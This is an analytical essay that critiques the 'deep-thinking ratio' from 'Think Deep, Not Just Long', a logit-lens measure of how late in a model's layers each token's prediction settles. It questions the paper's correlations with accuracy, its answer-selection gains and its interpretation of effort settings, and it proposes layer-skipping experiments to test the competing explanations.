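*Think Deep, Not Just Long*, by researchers at the University of Virginia and Google, measures how many of an answer's tokens get their prediction only in the last layers. The procedure for each token is:

1. Apply the logit lens after every layer.
2. Compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between that layer's probabilities and the final ones. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no token in common.
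3. Find the first layer at which the divergence is 0.5 or less.
4. Count the token as a deep-thinking token if that layer is in roughly the last 15 percent of the stack.

In GPT-OSS-120B, which has 36 layers, the last step covers layers 31 to 36. The *deep-thinking ratio* is the fraction of the answer's tokens that are deep-thinking tokens.

A threshold of 0.5 is easy to meet. If the final layer gives "13" a probability of 100 percent, an earlier layer meets the threshold once it gives "13" about 30 percent, even if it gives the other 70 percent to "12".

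A prediction also counts as settled once it has come close to the final one, even if it later moves away, because the method uses the lowest divergence reached so far. The researchers nevertheless describe this as a strict notion of settling. If a prediction comes close to the final one at layer 12, moves away at layer 13 and returns at layer 34, the method records layer 12. A token counts as deep-thinking only if no layer before the last few came near the final prediction, so the ratio misses tokens whose predictions came close early but changed again late.

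### How well the ratio tracks accuracy

The researchers tested eight settings: GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high effort, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's outputs, and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. Each answered every question in AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 (another mathematics competition) and GPQA Diamond 25 times. For each setting and benchmark, the researchers sorted the answers into five equal bins by their ratio and correlated the ratio with accuracy across the bins.

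The correlation averaged 0.687 over the 32 combinations, compared with 0.605 for self-certainty, a measure of how far the final probabilities are from an even spread over the vocabulary. The average correlation for answer length was −0.594, so longer answers tended to be less accurate.

The deep-thinking ratio's advantage over length is smaller than it looks. Preferring shorter answers changes length's average correlation with accuracy from −0.594 to +0.594. The ratio's overall lead over this rule comes entirely from GPT-OSS-120B at low effort, where longer answers were mostly more accurate and the rule did badly. In the other seven settings, the rule averaged 0.75 and the ratio averaged 0.68.

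The correlation was negative in two cases, −0.66 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking on AIME 2024 and −0.19 for GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort on the same problems. GPT-OSS-20B's correlations on the other two sets of competition problems were also weak, at 0.16 and 0.25.

Sorting answers into bins makes correlations much higher, because averaging removes most of the variation between individual answers. When Meng and colleagues sorted 8,000 answers by how late their entropy dropped, accuracy climbed steadily from 17 percent in the lowest group to 41 percent in the highest, but the rank correlation across individual answers was only about 0.15. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports correlations of 0.20 to 0.37 between accuracy and a measure based on token confidence in five reasoning models. The measure is different, but correlations of that size are more realistic for single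 answers than 0.687.

*Think Deep, Not Just Long* also doesn't report controlling for question difficulty. If answers to every question go into the same five bins, the top bin can fill with answers to easy questions and the bottom bin with answers to hard ones. The ratio would then correlate with accuracy even if it didn't differ between right and wrong answers to the same question.

The result also depends on the choice of distance. For GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort on AIME 2025, replacing the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the KL divergence changed the correlation from 0.87 to −0.70. The researchers attribute this to the KL divergence's numerical instability. Another possible reason is that they kept the threshold at 0.5, which is much harder to meet with the KL divergence. When the final layer is certain of a token, an earlier layer must give that token a probability of at least 61 percent,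 compared with about 30 percent under the Jensen–Shannon divergence. In a separate test on GPQA, lowering the Jensen–Shannon threshold to 0.25, which requires about 58 percent, flattened the relationship with accuracy. The correlation may therefore depend on a loose definition of settling.

### Choosing among answers

Selecting among several answers to the same question is a better test because it holds difficulty fixed. The researchers started 48 answers per question and calculated each one's ratio from its first 50 tokens. To save compute, they finished only the 24 answers with the highest ratios, then took a majority vote among those.

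| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | Vote over all 48 | Vote over the best 24 by ratio |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 92.7% | 94.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 92.7% | 93.3% |
| HMMT 2025 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.8% | 74.7% |

Token use on AIME 2025 fell by about half, from 307,600 to 155,400 tokens per question. Keeping a random 24 answers would save just as much, so only accuracy can show whether the ratio picks good ones. The gain of 2 points on AIME 2025 is less than one problem out of 30. The paper also reports the full vote's accuracy on these problems as 90.0 percent elsewhere, so its two baseline figures differ by more than the gain. Selection by ratio improved Qwen3-4B-Thinking's accuracy by 2 to 3 points on three of the four benchmarks and left the fourth unchanged, which makes some real effect more likely. On GPQA, though, selecting by self-certainty worked better for GPT-OSS-120B,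 at 76.0 percent.

If the selection does work, it may be because a high ratio in the first 50 tokens indicates a more promising way of starting, however many layers the later steps need. It probably isn't because the ratio measures how much computation went into solving the problem. Measuring the ratio over the first 50 tokens gave slightly better results on AIME 2025 than measuring it over the whole answer, yet after 50 tokens a model has barely begun to restate the question. In the paper's sample answers, GPT-OSS-120B spends its first sentences setting up coordinates. A high ratio doesn't seem to indicate a shorter answer either, because the 24 answers kept were about as long as the average.

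Meng and colleagues built the same idea into the way a base model writes. Their collapse depth for a token is the first of seven tested layers at which entropy is at most 0.25 nats, divided by the number of layers. They average this over the answer to get D, and score the answer as

score = 4 × log(probability of the answer) + 5 × D

The sampler writes an answer in blocks. After each block, it tries ten times to rewrite the text from a random point, and it tends to keep a new version if the score is higher. D can't exceed 1, so depth can add at most 5 to the score. With that bonus, an answer can outscore one up to 3.5 times as probable, so depth matters mainly when choosing between answers of similar probability.

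Adding D improved accuracy in all 12 combinations of three models and four benchmarks, by a median of about 4 points over the same sampler without it. The median gain over Power-SMC, the best of the samplers that used only the answer's probability, was 0.9 points. The standard error on a 500-problem test is about 1.9 points. For DeepSeek-Math-7B on GPQA, sampling at a low temperature, which favours the most likely tokens, beat all of these methods.

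D also depends on how uncertain the model's final prediction is. If that prediction is split evenly between two words, its entropy is 0.69 nats, so the token never meets the threshold and receives the maximum depth, even if both words were already in the lead at layer 5. Answers with many open choices of wording therefore get a high D. But the choice of layers in which D is measured still mattered. When Meng and colleagues measured it only in the first four layers, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 76.7 to 72.8 percent, below the 74.8 percent they got without D.

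Another measure suggests that the internal signal carries information beyond the length of the answer. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (Furuya and Tanimura, 2026) tracks how far the running vector moves from one token to the next, giving more weight to the layers that change it most. In Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, this measure helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones even among answers of similar length. The difference was weaker in models without reasoning training, and in subjects such as history and law. The result shows that the vectors move differently in right and wrong answers, but not that right answers use more layers.

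### Why the ratio falls at higher effort

At a given effort setting, a higher deep-thinking ratio was associated with better answers from GPT-OSS-120B. But raising the effort setting, which changes only an instruction in the prompt, made the model more accurate on AIME 2025 and GPQA while lowering its deep-thinking ratio.

They suggest that at higher effort the model writes smaller steps, so each token needs less revision in the late layers, but the model runs many more passes in total. They also caution that the ratio may not be comparable between models or between modes of one model.

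A lower ratio doesn't have to mean less deep computation, because the ratio is an average. The researchers compare two answers that GPT-OSS-120B gave to the same geometry problem at medium effort:

| | Tokens | Deep-thinking ratio | Deep-thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 27,724 | 13.9% | about 3,850 |
| Right answer | 3,725 | 19.0% | about 710 |

The wrong answer had a lower proportion of deep-thinking tokens than the correct one, but more than five times as many in total. If we used the total instead of the proportion, we would conclude that the model reasoned more deeply when it was wrong.

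The ratio could also fall because a longer answer contains a larger share of easy tokens. In the paper's illustration, words such as "and" and "is" converge early, while the results that follow "+" and "=" converge late. The number "13" converges earlier after the model has written it once. A long chain of thought that keeps restating its results would therefore have a lower ratio, even if each new calculation used as many layers as before.

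An invented example shows that both explanations can produce the same figure:

| | Calculation tokens | Other tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 200, of which 50% are deep | 800, of which 10% are deep | 18% |
| High effort, more easy tokens | 1,000, of which 50% are deep | 9,000, of which 10% are deep | 14% |
| High effort, smaller steps | 2,000, of which 30% are deep | 8,000, of which 10% are deep | 14% |

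The mix of tokens changes with the difficulty of the problem. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) examined the tokens that most strongly activated certain internal features of a model. When the model reasoned before answering, numbers made up 17 percent of these tokens on easy problems and 8 percent on hard ones, while ordinary words rose from 28 to 38 percent. Because the paper compared levels of difficulty rather than levels of effort, its results make it plausible that the mix also changes with effort, but they don't show that such a change caused the fall in the ratio.

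There is also indirect evidence that length replaces depth. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy fell sharply on problems with more equations when it answered without written steps, but stayed between 83 and 88 percent when it wrote them out. Written steps can therefore do work that doesn't fit into one pass. The evidence is indirect because the experiment compares writing steps with writing none, and a model at low effort already writes out its reasoning.

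To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare a short and a long solution that derive the same intermediate result, such as that a rectangle's width is twice its height. They would skip the last few layers at the token where each solution first states the result, since later mentions could be copies. If the extra steps in the long solution replace some of the work done in those layers, skipping the layers should do less damage there than in the short solution, and deleting the extra steps just before the result should increase the damage again. If the long solution merely contains more easy tokens, skipping the layers should do about as much damage in both.

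Running one fixed text through the model under both effort instructions would instead test whether the instruction itself changes how the layers process a given token. Neither experiment requires new training, and GPT-OSS-120B's weights are public.
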